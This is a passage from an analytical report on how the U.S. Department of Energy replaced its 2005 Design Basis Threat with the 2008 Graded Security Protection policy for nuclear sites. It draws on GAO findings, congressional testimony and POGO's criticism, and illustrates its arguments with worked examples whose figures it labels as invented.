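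Some of the delays arose because officials at some sites thought they did not have to meet the 2005 DBT if they planned to remove their Category I material eventually. One such site called itself "non-enduring", although it expected to hold the material until 2014 or later. Headquarters officials told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that these sites had misread the policy. A site that planned to remove its material could use temporary measures, such as extra guards, instead of permanent construction, but those measures had to meet the full standard unless senior officials approved a deviation.

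DOE's rules distinguished waivers from exceptions. GAO explained that a waiver required the site to compensate for the weakness, for instance by adding guards or curtailing operations. Under an exception, DOE accepted a vulnerability that the site could not feasibly correct or adequately compensate for. POGO and the newspapers generally called all these deviations waivers, so it is not always clear from their reports how much risk DOE had accepted.

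The best-documented case outside Livermore is Y-12, the main store of highly enriched uranium. POGO (2006) objected in a letter to Bodman that he had granted Y-12 a waiver because it could meet neither the 2003 nor the 2005 DBT. The group said Y-12 executives had told its investigators that the site needed 300 more guards to keep attackers away from the uranium. Officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times that the site did not meet the requirements and that DOE had given it an "extension" until a new storage building was ready. The newspaper reported that Y-12 had 527 guards, while Peter Stockton of POGO, a former security consultant to DOE, thought it needed 800.

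Y-12's spokesman, Steven Wyatt, said that the guards could defend the site and that an asteroid was more likely to hit Oak Ridge than terrorists were to gain the access and time to build and detonate a nuclear device there. POGO asked why, if so, DOE was spending an extra half a billion dollars a year across the weapons complex to prevent that. The DBT required a site to be able to defeat the specified force however unlikely an attack was, so neither Wyatt's comparison nor his confidence in the guards showed that Y-12 met the standard.

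Y-12 was also relying on a building that was still years from completion. POGO reported that the building's estimated cost had risen from $97 million to more than $500 million and that its opening had been delayed from 2008 to at least 2010. Officials told the Los Angeles Times it would be finished in 2009.

The evidence for Hanford is weaker. POGO officials told Lobsenz in 2008 that DOE had waived the 2005 DBT there too. The Inspector General had described a three-year exception, granted in April 2006 to an unnamed site that planned to ship its material elsewhere by the end of fiscal year 2009. Hanford had such a plan, so it may be the unnamed site. Between December 2003 and April 2006, DOE had told the unnamed site to plan on shipping its material away, then to plan on keeping it until 2035, and then to return to the plan to ship it.

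DOE gave Livermore the kind of exemption that other sites had wrongly assumed they had. NNSA had told Congress in June 2006 that the laboratory would meet the 2005 DBT. In October 2007 it decided to remove the Category I material and declared Livermore non-enduring, and the Acting Deputy Secretary agreed in a memo of 7 March 2008. According to GAO, Livermore would have to meet only the 2003 DBT, and the money saved on upgrades would help pay for moving the material. DOE still required denial of task. The plan avoided heavy spending on defences for a building that would soon be empty, but it left some of the material there, under the weaker standard, for up to four more years.

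### The inspection at Livermore

DOE's Office of Independent Oversight, the inspectors within HSS, visited Livermore from 15 to 24 April 2008. They staged a force-on-force exercise at the Superblock, the building that held the plutonium and highly enriched uranium, with mock attackers based on the 2003 DBT. They also ran smaller tests of particular skills, such as putting on chemical masks in time, and examined the laboratory's alarms, records and security planning. Their ratings ran from "effective performance" through "needs improvement" to "significant weakness". Livermore received the lowest rating in two of seven areas, as GAO reported in March 2009:

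| Area | Deficiencies | Rating |
|---|---:|---|
| Guard force | 13 | Significant weakness |
| Protection of classified documents and other items | 7 | Significant weakness |
| Alarms, barriers and other physical systems | 7 | Needs improvement |
| Security planning and management | 7 | Needs improvement |
| Personnel security | 4 | Effective performance |
| Control and accounting of nuclear material | 0 | Effective performance |
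| Cyber security | 16 | Outside GAO's review |
| **Total** | **54** | |

The guards did well in individual qualification tests but poorly as a team. They communicated badly, some did not go to their assigned positions, and their commanders failed to direct them effectively. A vehicle-mounted machine gun that was central to the site's defence plan had many technical faults, and environmental concerns had prevented officers from training with it at the nearby range.

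GAO wrote that the guards "performed poorly" but did not publish the outcome of the mock battle. Lobsenz reported that the guards had failed to defeat the attackers. The exercise's controllers failed to pass on information about simulated events, such as explosions, that might have affected the result. The inspectors and the laboratory blamed those errors on a lack of practice at running such exercises. The controllers' errors do not explain the guards' poor teamwork or the faulty weapon.

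Livermore passed an exercise against the 2003 threat in December 2006 but then held no full exercise for 16 months, although DOE required one every year. As a result, its guards lost much of the skill they needed to carry out their approved plan for defeating the specified force. In September 2007 the local NNSA office rated the laboratory's security satisfactory in every respect, relying partly on the contractor's records. The contractor's quarterly reports recorded that tests had taken place but did not give the results.

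Those involved disagreed about the cause. Livermore ranked the allocation of resources first in its own analysis, while the inspectors thought the laboratory had enough money and staff. NNSA's headquarters security officials blamed a lack of training. Officials also told GAO that a change of contractor in October 2007 had distracted employees from security, that experienced staff had left after NNSA declared the site non-enduring, and that repeated changes to the DBT between 2003 and 2005 had made vulnerability assessments harder to complete. The exemption meant to save money on upgrades may thus have weakened the existing defences. After the laboratory increased their training, the guards performed successfully in four full exercises in August and November 2008.

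### Moving material to fewer sites

DOE could also cut security costs by storing its material in fewer places, without assuming a weaker attacker. GAO found that combining three storage areas at Savannah River would free more than 100 guards and could save over $100 million in expected costs of meeting the 2004 DBT. At Hanford, a delay in shipping material away would add about $85 million a year. POGO had estimated that halving the number of sites could save $3 billion, and said internal e-mails showed that DOE had ignored insiders who suggested consolidating to save money.

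DOE set up a committee in February 2005 to coordinate the moves, but its leadership changed often and it worked slowly. DOE planned to send Hanford's material to Savannah River, which could not store some of it in its existing form and had no facility to dispose of it permanently. DOE also had to give Congress a report on disposal before it could ship more material to the main candidate site, and by late 2006 that report was more than four years overdue. POGO quoted GAO's October 2007 finding that DOE's plans were still incomplete and that consolidation across the whole complex had not begun.

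These delays undermined the case for the exemptions. Sites had put off upgrades because they expected the material to leave, but it stayed.

Individual sites made some progress. In 2005 DOE had 11 sites with Category I material, and by March 2008 POGO counted nine. One reduction came at Idaho, where DOE merged the neighbouring sites in February 2005 and moved the known Category I material out of one of them that May. The other came at Sandia, where NNSA finished removing the material in February 2008, seven months ahead of schedule.

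POGO wanted Livermore emptied just as quickly, by early 2009. It estimated that guarding the material cost the laboratory about $40 million a year. Livermore expected the removal to cost $41.3 million over five years, so the savings could cover that expense about a year after the material was gone. POGO also quoted a laboratory spokesman who said in 2006 that 80 percent of the plutonium was surplus and had been boxed for shipping for 12 years.

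GAO agreed with officials that they could not speed up the removal much. Workers had to stabilise the material and package it to DOE's standards, which took about two months for each package of plutonium oxide. Livermore planned to ship more than 250 packages. The processing equipment already ran around the clock, and other sites had no room for unpackaged material. By August 2008 Livermore had reduced its stock of Category I and II material by about a third from its 2006 level, and it planned to remove the rest by the end of fiscal year 2012.

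## Why the department replaced the policy in August 2008

On 12 March 2008, five months before DOE replaced the DBT, Glenn Podonsky told a House subcommittee that the policy needed another look. Podonsky was responsible for the DBT as head of HSS. DOE was still officially committed to meeting the 2005 DBT that year, but he said it was re-examining what it spent on the standard because the intelligence behind it was "somewhat dated", according to the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy National Security Programs* (2009). Lobsenz quoted the phrase as "rather dated" in August 2008.

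Podonsky wanted newer and more specific intelligence. In March 2007 he asked DOE's director of intelligence to analyse the threat to each site separately, because the existing assessment was generic. He did not get the analysis, and in January 2008 he sent a more detailed request, copying in the Deputy Secretary and the three under secretaries. When he told Congress that the DBT needed re-examining, he apparently still lacked the analysis that could have shown whether it was too strict or too lenient.

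In the same answer, he said that DOE had to balance the cost of physical security against known threats and did not want to keep adding money and guards as the threat changed. He thought physical security was already adequate at a number of sites, and he was more worried about cyber security. He also questioned whether DOE should keep planning for "composite adversaries", by which he apparently meant imaginary attackers who combine the strengths of several real groups.

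Podonsky told the subcommittee that DOE complied with the 2003 design basis threat. A month later, his inspectors watched Livermore's guards perform poorly against an attacking force based on that policy.

The department was still years away from full compliance with the 2005 DBT. In written answers after the hearing, James Rispoli, who ran DOE's cleanup programme, gave the latest completion dates for each site. Pantex, Savannah River and the transport office would finish in fiscal year 2008, and Nevada a year later. Y-12 and Los Alamos would take until fiscal year 2011, and Idaho until the end of fiscal year 2013. Podonsky wrote in his own answers that a 2008 revision of the DBT was under review. He mentioned a meeting on 10 June, so he must have written the answers in the last two months before the new policy came out.

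### The order and its explanation

DOE approved Order 470.3B on 12 August 2008. Only the order's cover sheet, DOE's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008), is public. It lists HSS as the office that initiated the order and shows that Order 470.3B cancelled the DBT order of 29 November 2005. DOE classified the policy as Secret and barred its release to foreign nationals. It also marked the policy as containing Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and special nuclear material.

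The public learned of the change from POGO on 25 August, but DOE's reasons took longer to emerge. At a House hearing on 13 May 2009, Representative Michael Turner asked Podonsky what had driven it. The members were about to leave for a vote, so Podonsky kept his opening statement to a few sentences and promised to answer questions later, but the discussion moved on to other subjects. He explained the policy in a written reply to two other members, Ellen Tauscher and James Langevin, which appears near the end of the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Department of Energy Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2010).

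Podonsky named two critical factors, the intelligence community's reassessment of the threat and DOE's need to base its defences on a broad range of possible attacks instead of a single worst case. He also listed more specific faults in the old policy, including its requirement of denial for all Category I material, which he said recent technical studies did not support. His is the fullest public account of DOE's case, and he headed the office that wrote both the new policy and the criticism of the old one.

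### A new estimate of the attackers

Podonsky said the numbers of attackers in the DBT had been "strongly influenced by a single data point", which he did not identify. The September 11 attacks are the most likely candidate, since intelligence analysts had argued over how to count the hijackers and POGO compared later DBTs with their number. Podonsky also said the intelligence products supporting the DBT no longer matched observed terrorist activity.

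If one attack determined the number, the criticism is reasonable, because a single case cannot show whether a group of that size is typical. But this is a reason to make a better estimate, which could have been higher. Podonsky did not publish the new number or write that it was lower. He wrote that the GSP "restructures the adversary numbers based on intelligence".

He also complained that the old numbers did not reflect improvements in how intelligence agencies analysed, detected and reported threats. He said the new policy was based partly on the ability of DOE, and of the government as a whole, to stop an attack or give early warning of it. He did not explain why better detection should change the number of attackers a site plans for. One plausible reason is that a larger group has more members who might give the plot away.

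The figures in this example are invented. Suppose each member of a group has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A group of *n* people then has a 0.95ⁿ chance of reaching the site undetected, which is 66 percent for 8 people and 44 percent for 16. If better intelligence work doubles each member's chance of exposing the plot to 10 percent, those figures fall to 43 percent and 19 percent. The larger group goes from being about two-thirds as likely as the smaller one to get through to less than half as likely. Better detection therefore makes large attacks rarer relative to small ones.

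The weakness of this argument is that better warning can make a large attack less likely, but it doesn't help guards defeat a group that the intelligence agencies missed. As GAO described it, DOE's risk equation had no term for likelihood, so planners who wanted to account for better warning may have had no obvious way to do so except by reducing the assumed number of attackers. DOE could have kept the larger number and asked senior officials to accept a risk they considered remote, much as James Noel of GAO had suggested in 2004.

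There is little public evidence about the reassessment. Lobsenz reported in August 2008 that the GSP came partly from new intelligence analyses that better assessed the terrorist threat to particular sites. Podonsky had been asking for such analyses, so he may have received them between March and August. But Lobsenz did not name his sources, and in 2009 Podonsky gave no title or date for the reassessment.

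DOE was more specific when it later proposed to change the GSP. Its undated *Notice of Intent to Revise DOE Order 470.3B* said that the Nuclear Security Threat Capabilities Assessment, a joint product of DOE's intelligence office and the Defense Intelligence Agency, had shown a need to adjust the numbers and capabilities of the attackers. According to GAO, a 2011 edition of that assessment described terrorists as less capable than the GSP assumed, which gives DOE some support. But that edition cannot show what analysts believed in 2008 or whether DOE's changes followed from the intelligence.

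A lower estimate of terrorist numbers also does not explain why DOE eased requirements at some sites and not others, just as a general judgement about terrorists cannot explain the two tiers of the 2003 DBT. POGO had learned that Pantex and the transport office would stay at the highest level, comparable to the 2004 DBT, while requirements at some other sites would fall. DOE may have kept a bigger margin where a loss would be worst. That choice is defensible, but it is based on a judgement about consequences rather than intelligence about the number of attackers.

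### Everything on the list, in one attack

Podonsky's other main complaint was about how sites used the Adversary Capabilities List, the classified companion to the DBT. Sites had interpreted the list to mean that they should plan for a single attack that used every capability on it. He wrote that the resulting scenarios "exceeded any known or anticipated terrorist threat".

This could happen even if every entry on the list was realistic, because checking each entry separately does not show whether the combination is credible. As a hypothetical example, a list might have five capabilities, each of which one terrorist group in five could obtain. If the capabilities were independent, only one group in 3,125 would have all five. In practice, a rich and well-organised group is likely to have several at once, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below one in five.

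The sites probably chose this reading out of caution. If a contractor's guards could defeat an attacker with everything on the list, they would seem able to defeat any lesser attacker too, and an inspector could hardly object that the test was too easy. Podonsky thought this reading had produced "significantly over-designed protection postures". He also thought it had left a gap, because force-on-force exercises had indicated a potentially significant weakness in how guards responded, which he described as "looking/leaning in one direction". He did not name the sites or give the results.

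A site can therefore spend too much and still be vulnerable. The table uses invented chances of success for two ways of deploying the same guards.

| Invented plan | Defeats the worst-case attack | Defeats a smaller attack by another route | Lower of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most guards placed to meet the worst case | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Guards spread out and ready to move | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

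If the assessment covers only the worst case, the first plan looks better, scoring 0.90 to the second plan's 0.80. Attackers who had studied the site or had help from an insider would choose the other route and have a 45 percent chance of winning. An assessment that covered both attacks would favour the second plan.

This part of DOE's case is persuasive in itself, and it doesn't depend on secret intelligence about terrorist numbers or require a smaller attacking force. A site could test its guards against several different attacks with the same number of attackers in each. Planning for several attacks might even cost more, because a defence that works in every direction can need more guards than one arranged for a single direction.

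The complaint about over-design is different because the remedy was to assume that no single group would have everything on the list. That assumption makes an attack easier to defeat even if the number of attackers stays the same, so DOE could have lowered the standard substantially in 2008 without changing that number. Public argument about DOE's threat policies has mostly been about the number of attackers, because sources gave those figures to POGO and the newspapers.

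### What sites had to do instead

DOE sorted the capabilities into two groups, "representative" and "sensitive", to stop sites from combining everything. Podonsky called this a viable way to reflect "reasonable aggregate threats", but he did not define either group. Elsewhere in the reply, he wrote that sites would use credible representative scenarios to evaluate their defences. The representative group therefore probably contains what a plausible attacker would bring, and those capabilities would count towards a site's rating. The sensitive group may contain less likely capabilities that analysts use to see how much the result would change, or ones that DOE wants fewer people to know about. If the sensitive capabilities do not affect the rating, moving an item from one group to the other changes the standard even if the order itself stays the same.

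The GSP also required sites to analyse scenarios that differed in the attackers' tactics, knowledge of the site, route and goal, and in the role of an insider. Podonsky wanted guard forces that could adjust their response to the actual attack.

Such guards need regular exercises, which Livermore and several other sites had struggled to provide. Analysts can run many scenarios on a computer, but Podonsky's evidence that guards were leaning one way had come from exercises. Analyzing a wider range of scenarios would not correct the habit unless guards also trained for them.

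The GSP also turned the terrorist methods described in intelligence reports into "tasks", and each site had to develop scenarios showing how it would perform against them. Under the DBT, Podonsky wrote, no specific policy or guidance required sites to show that they could perform against these methods. A site could satisfy the DBT without considering the latest ones. The new requirement could make the standard harder to meet, and it would have been just as useful with the old number of attackers. It also let DOE respond to new intelligence without arguing again over the size of the attacking force.

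Finally, sites were to give "appropriate credit" for security technology when they evaluated their defences. Better sensors can give guards more time and better barriers can hold attackers longer, so ignoring them would understate a site's strength and lead it to hire guards it didn't need. But the credit is only justified if the equipment works. Giving full credit to the unproven sensors and aircraft that one site was counting on in 2006 would have raised the site's rating without making it safer.

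### The Scenario Development Review Team

A wider choice of scenarios created a risk that sites would choose the ones they could pass. Sites had also interpreted the DBT inconsistently, according to Podonsky, so some with similar assets protected them to different standards. To address both problems, DOE used the Scenario Development Review Team, a process in which people from across the department examined the scenarios a site proposed to use.

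Each team included vulnerability analysts and other specialists from around the complex, as well as security representatives from HSS and the federal site offices. Analysts from other sites due for review also observed and took part. The teams were supposed to apply the GSP, the Adversary Capabilities List and DOE's threat guidance in the same way at every site. They also produced a scoping agreement for each site, which presumably settled what its vulnerability assessment would cover. POGO's sources were probably describing this process in August 2008 when they said that a committee of experts would analyse the requirements at each site.

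Peer review among analysts is a sensible way to find unrealistic assumptions, whether they overstate or understate the threat. An analyst from Pantex might notice that another site had given its attackers an impossible collection of equipment or had left out an awkward route. Reviewers also see how other sites have handled the same problem before their own turn comes.

The arrangement had limited independence. Podonsky wrote that the responsible programme office would oversee the reviews, so NNSA would oversee those at its own sites. NNSA also had to pay for any defences the scenarios showed to be necessary. Outside analysts and HSS staff could resist a scenario that was too easy, but every organisation he listed belonged to DOE or worked for it. HSS had its own difficulty, because it helped to settle the scenarios and its inspectors would later judge the sites.

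Danielle Brian of POGO objected that the GSP seemed to encourage inconsistency. Lobsenz reported that she asked why sites needed different requirements if they were all guarding the same thing, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Podonsky had made much the same complaint about the DBT. But Brian treated all highly enriched uranium and plutonium as one kind of target, whereas DOE distinguished between materials by how easily someone could use them in a weapon. The review teams could hold sites with the same kind of material to the same standard, but they could not settle whether DOE had drawn the right distinctions.

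None of this required a lower standard. If two similar sites had different levels of protection, DOE could have made them consistent by raising the weaker one to the level of the stronger. Whether consistency saved money depended on which site's scenarios the teams thought more realistic. Podonsky thought the old scenarios were exaggerated, which suggests that he expected many of them to become less demanding.

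### Taking "threat" out of the title

Podonsky wrote that the department changed the name because "design basis threat" sounded like an assessment of the threat, when the document was a policy for planning security. He had already called the word "threat" a misnomer in 2004.

The old name caused confusion about the difference between a threat estimate and a protection policy. In 2004 much of the dispute between GAO and DOE was about whether the DBT's numbers had to match the Postulated Threat, which was the intelligence estimate. Calling the order a protection policy made it clearer that DOE was exercising its own judgement, and made a gap between its numbers and the estimate look less like a mistake it had to explain.

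The GSP changed the policy's name more than its function. In 2014, GAO still called it a threat policy and said it specified the potential size and capabilities of the forces that sites must defend against, as the DBT had. DOE later restored the old title in the order that replaced the GSP, *DOE O 470.3C, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order*.

### GAO's confirmation that requirements fell

In the clearest official statement about the direction of the change, GAO wrote in its 2014 report on NNSA's security that HSS had "reduced some security requirements" in 2008 to reflect updated intelligence community assessments of what potential adversaries could do. GAO contrasted this with the years after September 2001, when successive versions of the policy had become more demanding.

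This supports DOE, because auditors who had followed the department's threat policies for a decade, and had criticised several of them, attributed the reductions to intelligence and did not mention the budget as a cause. But the statement is background in a report about later reforms, and GAO did not say that it had compared the size of the reductions with the assessments, as it had done for the 2003 DBT.

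GAO also wrote of reduced "requirements" rather than fewer attackers, so DOE may have reduced the number of attackers, their equipment, the strictness of the protection strategy, or some combination of these. New intelligence about terrorists would be a good reason for the first two, but it would not by itself explain a change in protection strategy, which depends on what someone could do with the material.

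According to GAO, the GSP also took more account of the differences between sites than earlier versions had. It gave organisations such as NNSA, and the sites themselves, more flexibility in designing and evaluating their defences. A warhead plant and a plutonium store have different weaknesses, so some flexibility makes sense. But that flexibility also gave sites more say in the tests they had to pass, so rigorous scenario reviews mattered more than they would have under the DBT.

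## How the 2008 policy tied protection to material and consequence

The 2005 DBT required a denial strategy at every site with Category I material. The GSP dropped that uniform requirement. In answers published by the House Armed Services Committee, Podonsky wrote that the old policy had not incorporated recent technical studies of nuclear material, and that the GSP used them to vary the protection strategy. DOE could therefore require less of some sites without changing its assumptions about the attackers.

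### Varying the strategy within Category I

Category I covers everything from complete warheads to plutonium powder, and GAO noted in 2004 that the risks range from the detonation of a finished weapon to the scattering of radioactive material. Requiring guards to keep intruders from reaching any Category I material amounts to assuming that every site faces the worst of these risks. If intruders could not cause a nuclear explosion with the material in a particular building, it is enough for guards to stop them on the way out.

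Podonsky did not name the technical studies, and DOE has good reason to keep them secret, since they would show which stores are the most dangerous. They presumably distinguished between Category I materials by what intruders could do with them on site. Weapons scientists can assess this without guessing what terrorists intend, so such studies give DOE a firmer basis for easing a requirement than a new estimate of terrorist numbers does. The studies could also show that a site needs stricter protection, but Podonsky mentioned only a requirement that had been too strict.

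In the 1990s, DOE's rules allowed protection strategies ranging from denial to the pursuit of escaping thieves. The 2003 DBT also allowed containment at some sites. DOE went back to denial for all Category I material in 2004 or 2005, and the GSP then restored the older practice of varying the strategy. The rule could have changed twice before a site that needed several years to build new vaults and barriers had finished.

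It is less clear whether the GSP also varied the number of attackers by target. Podonsky wrote in a single sentence that the policy used intelligence to restructure the numbers and that it "maintains a 'graded' security program" based on the attractiveness of the material and the consequence of losing it. He may have meant that DOE graded the number of attackers, or only the protection. According to POGO, requirements fell at some sites but not at Pantex or the transport office, which suggests that DOE still used more than one size of attacking force.

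Later documents also suggest that DOE graded both the attacker and the protection in 2008, as it was apparently doing by 2021. DOE slides from 2021 describe a change to the "existing Graded Threat Axis" in the DBT order that followed the GSP. *Physical Protection Program*, a DOE order from the same year, refers to "protection levels" defined in that DBT order. However, DOE did not grade everything, since a 2011 order applied a single tactical doctrine to sites with nuclear weapons, Category I material or targets for radiological sabotage.

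### Four policies compared

The table below shows what is public about each policy. The exact numbers of attackers are secret for all of them. The entries for 1999 and 2003 come from GAO, and those for the 2005 strategy come from Podonsky. Entries marked "reported" come from POGO's unnamed sources. Lobsenz separately confirmed that DOE had adopted the GSP, but he relied on POGO for the levels.

| Policy | Complete weapons | Category I material with an improvised nuclear device concern | Other Category I material |
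|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 DBT | Attackers: a relatively small group. Strategy: sites interpreted denial differently | Attackers: the same group. Strategy: as for weapons; some sites did not know whether they had a concern | Attackers: the same group. Strategy: mostly containment at cleanup sites |
| 2003 DBT | Attackers: a substantially larger group. Strategy: denial of task | Attackers: fewer than for weapons, more than in 1999. Strategy: denial of access or denial of task | Attackers: as for sites with a concern. Strategy: containment |
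| 2005 DBT | Attackers: 2004 level at Pantex and the transport office (reported). Strategy: denial; which kind is not public | Attackers: about 25 percent fewer than in 2004 (reported). Strategy: denial; which kind is not public |
| 2008 GSP | Attackers: comparable to 2004 at Pantex and the transport office (reported). Strategy: not public | Attackers: not public. Strategy: not public, but DOE no longer required denial for all Category I material |

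POGO named Pantex and the transport office rather than complete weapons in general. Its investigator Peter Stockton told Lobsenz that the GSP would also maintain requirements at other sites that handle warheads. Neither POGO nor Lobsenz said which sites' requirements would fall.

A site can also move to another column while the policy stays the same. If a technical study found that intruders could not cause a nuclear explosion with a site's material, DOE would no longer treat an improvised nuclear device as a concern there, and the site might no longer need denial. To judge how far protection fell in 2008, an outsider would have to know which sites DOE placed in each column and what it required of them.

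### The improvised nuclear device objection

DOE's independent inspectors had criticised the middle column in 2003. They told GAO that a site where an improvised nuclear device was a concern should meet the same requirements as a site with complete weapons, because the worst outcome at both was a nuclear explosion. DOE's Office of Security defended the lower number of attackers by citing its experts' opinion.

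GAO agreed with the inspectors. It was not persuaded that a finished weapon was so much more effective at causing mass casualties or panic that DOE should assume fewer attackers at sites where the concern was an improvised device. It recommended that DOE re-examine grading at these sites. DOE replied in general terms that it would consider the recommendations and that its DBT accounted for the possible consequences of losing any of its nuclear assets.

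The inspectors were using DOE's own reasoning. If the possible harm justifies preparing for a larger attacking force at a warhead plant, it should do so at any site where the harm would be comparable. DOE could fairly have ranked the sites differently because an improvised device would probably be less powerful than a finished weapon and might not work at all, which lowers the expected harm, but this has no bearing on how many people would attack.

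In 2008, Stockton told Lobsenz that the GSP could weaken protection for highly enriched uranium, even though warheads have sophisticated locking devices and loose uranium does not. The studies he mentioned are not identified, and he was a long-standing critic of DOE. But if he was right, a finished weapon is not always more dangerous for terrorists to reach than loose uranium, and a policy that always ranks weapons highest may be wrong at some sites.

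The 2003 DBT partly compensated for assuming a smaller attacking force at sites with an improvised nuclear device concern. Those sites might have to practise denial of access, DOE's strictest strategy, while sites guarding weapons against theft could practise the less strict denial of task. But guards who can keep a small group away from the material may still fail against a larger one, so the stricter strategy did not fully address the inspectors' concern.

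The table does not show whether the GSP also assumed fewer attackers at these sites than at Pantex. This is its most important gap, because a lower number would be hardest to justify at these sites.

### Changing the attacker or the required assurance

In 2003, some DOE officials and one Defense Department official had a broader objection. They told GAO that they did not want the assumed number of terrorists to depend on the target at all.

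DOE could instead assume the same attackers everywhere and vary how sure each site must be of defeating them. The usual risk formula already allows for this. Rearranged, it gives the lowest acceptable effectiveness:

P(effective) ≥ 1 − acceptable risk / (P(attack) × consequence)

In an invented case, the acceptable risk is 0.10 and planners treat an attack as certain. A weapons store with a consequence score of 1 needs defences with at least a 0.90 chance of winning, while a material store with a score of 0.5 needs only 0.80. Planners can therefore set a lower requirement for the material store without claiming that fewer people would attack it.

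The graded threat approach would keep the required chance at 0.90 for both stores but assume, say, twelve attackers at the weapons store and eight at the material store. The two methods can give the same result at one site and different results at another. The figures below, also invented, are for two material stores.

| Invented material store | Chance of defeating eight attackers | Chance of defeating twelve attackers | Policy that varies the attacker (0.90 against eight) | Policy that varies the assurance (0.80 against twelve) |
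|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Store A | 0.90 | 0.80 | passes | passes |
| Store B | 0.95 | 0.40 | passes | fails |

Store B looks better than Store A against eight attackers, but its defences collapse against twelve. A policy that varies the assumed attacker doesn't require anyone to discover this weakness. Assessing both stores against twelve attackers would reveal it and also record the 20 percent chance of failure that DOE is accepting at Store A.

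Varying the required assurance is difficult in practice because the difference between 0.80 and 0.90 is hard to measure. Guards with a true 0.80 chance of winning would still win at least nine out of ten exercises 38 percent of the time, and running ten full exercises at one a year would take a decade. Analysts would have to rely on computer simulations, whose results depend on their assumptions. It is much simpler to require a site to beat a smaller group and then test it with that many mock attackers. DOE could partly address the measurement problem by assessing every site against the larger group and setting wide bands for the required assurance, so that it wouldn't have to distinguish between scores a few points apart.

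Grading the attacker can also make the reasoning circular. Under a 2026 Department of Energy order, sites consider roll-up, a rule that can move scattered lots of material into a higher category, when the defined attackers are capable of gathering the lots together. A smaller group might not be able to do that, so the material could stay in a lower category, with less protection, partly because DOE had assumed a smaller group.

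The Defense Department official was therefore right that the harm an attack could cause is a good reason to demand more assurance or a stricter protection strategy. That harm justifies changing the assumed number of attackers only if it also affects how many people would take part.

### Would terrorists send more people after a weapon?

The 2003 Postulated Threat gives some support to DOE's view that terrorists would prefer a finished weapon. According to GAO, the intelligence agencies expected a relatively small group but thought a larger one possible if that was the only way to achieve an important strategic goal. A group that valued a warhead more highly might commit more people to getting it.

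The same passage also supports the inspectors. Causing a nuclear explosion at a DOE site would surely count as an important strategic goal, whether terrorists used a finished weapon or an improvised device. The argument based on attackers' preferences is therefore much stronger for material that intruders could only steal than for material at a site where an improvised nuclear device is a concern.

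Terrorists' preferences also depend on how well each target is defended, so planners who reduce protection at a less attractive target can make it the preferred one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists value a weapon at 1 and a quantity of material at 0.6, and choose the target with the higher value multiplied by their chance of success. If they have a 10 percent chance at the weapons store and a 20 percent chance at the material store, the weapon scores 0.10 and the material 0.12, so they choose the material. DOE could safely let the material store be somewhat weaker than the weapons store, but only while the terrorists' chance of success there stays below about 17 percent.

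Kirkham and Kuperman, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted that anyone knows enough to make such adjustments. In *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (2013), funded by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, they argued that the government lacks reliable information about the relative consequences of attacks on different facilities and about how much adversaries value each one. They also noted that material is arguably easier to steal than a complete weapon, partly because it is usually under lower security.

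Their survey shows little agreement on even the likelihood of nuclear terrorism. The political scientist John Mueller put the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a nuclear weapon at far below one in a million, while Graham Allison of Harvard estimated a 50 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade. Although these are estimates of different things, they are so far apart that there is little hope of measuring how much more terrorists want a warhead than a container of plutonium.

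Using a single number of attackers for every site is also an assumption about terrorists, because this uncertainty does not show that they value all targets equally. If that assumption is wrong, DOE spends too much on guarding material. But if DOE wrongly assumes a smaller force at a site where intruders could cause a nuclear explosion, the guards may lose to a larger force than they prepared for.

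### "Guarding the same thing"

Danielle Brian of POGO asked why sites "guarding the same thing" needed different requirements. DOE had a good answer for material in different forms. Thieves would need longer to turn some forms into a weapon, so containment may be enough for those forms. Her question is harder to answer if two sites hold the same material in the same form. The possible harm and the difficulty of using the material are then the same, so only local conditions, such as site layout, could justify different defences.

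Kirkham and Kuperman similarly complained that differences between government agencies left identical or functionally equivalent nuclear assets under different levels of security. They wanted a uniform DBT for every facility that posed a risk of catastrophic nuclear terrorism, including civilian power reactors. If a private operator could not afford to meet it, they argued, the government should supply the extra security rather than "reduce artificially the posited threat". They concentrated on the NRC, whose methods are more public than DOE's. Government-supplied security would not help DOE much, because the government already pays for security at DOE sites.

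DOE therefore still has to decide how to use a limited number of guards. Podonsky told the House Armed Services Committee that NNSA based its security investments on the harm that could follow from a threat, and that preventing the loss of control of a nuclear weapon was among the highest priorities. Sending guards first to the sites where a defeat would be worst is sensible, but DOE can also do that under a uniform DBT by improving those sites first and recording that the others fall short of the standard.

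Some sites might fall short of a standard for years, as several did under the 2005 DBT, and managers may stop taking it seriously if they see no prospect of meeting it. Requiring sites to defend against fewer attackers gives managers a goal they can achieve. This is the most practical argument for grading the attacker, but it concerns the management of sites and budgets, and the resulting number is based little on what terrorists might do. A lower assurance requirement or a dated interim target would also give managers an achievable goal, while still planning for the larger group of attackers.

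Tying protection to material also gives sites a reason to hold less of the most dangerous material and to keep it in a smaller area, whatever attackers they expect. Podonsky wrote that DOE wanted each site's plan for carrying out the GSP to minimise the "footprint" of its nuclear material. At the same 2009 hearing, Thomas D'Agostino, then head of NNSA, said that a planned uranium building at Y-12 would reduce the plant's security footprint from 150 acres to 15 and help save more than $200 million a year. Guards who no longer have to cover the other 135 acres can defend the remaining 15 more heavily against a group of any size.

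## Was the threat lowered to fit the budget?

POGO disclosed the GSP in an August 2008 statement, in which Peter Stockton said, "When DOE can't meet its own rules, it changes the rules." Lobsenz reported that POGO and other critics thought DOE had adopted the policy largely to save money. DOE said that the intelligence had changed and that the old policy had led sites to plan badly. These accounts can both be partly true, because a department short of money can also have good reasons to lower a standard.

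### POGO's case

POGO argued from the order of events that DOE had lowered the threat to fit its budget. It said that when the 2004 standard proved expensive, DOE "watered down" the policy in 2005 instead of quickly moving its nuclear material to fewer sites. By 2008 several sites were going to miss even the reduced standard, and in April Livermore's guards did badly in an exercise against a force smaller than the one in that standard. Four months later DOE replaced the policy again.

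The timing supports the charge more strongly than POGO's statement did. Sites had to meet the 2005 DBT by 30 September 2008, the end of the fiscal year. DOE cancelled it on 12 August, seven weeks before the deadline, when several sites were still years from complying. After that, the deadline no longer applied to them.

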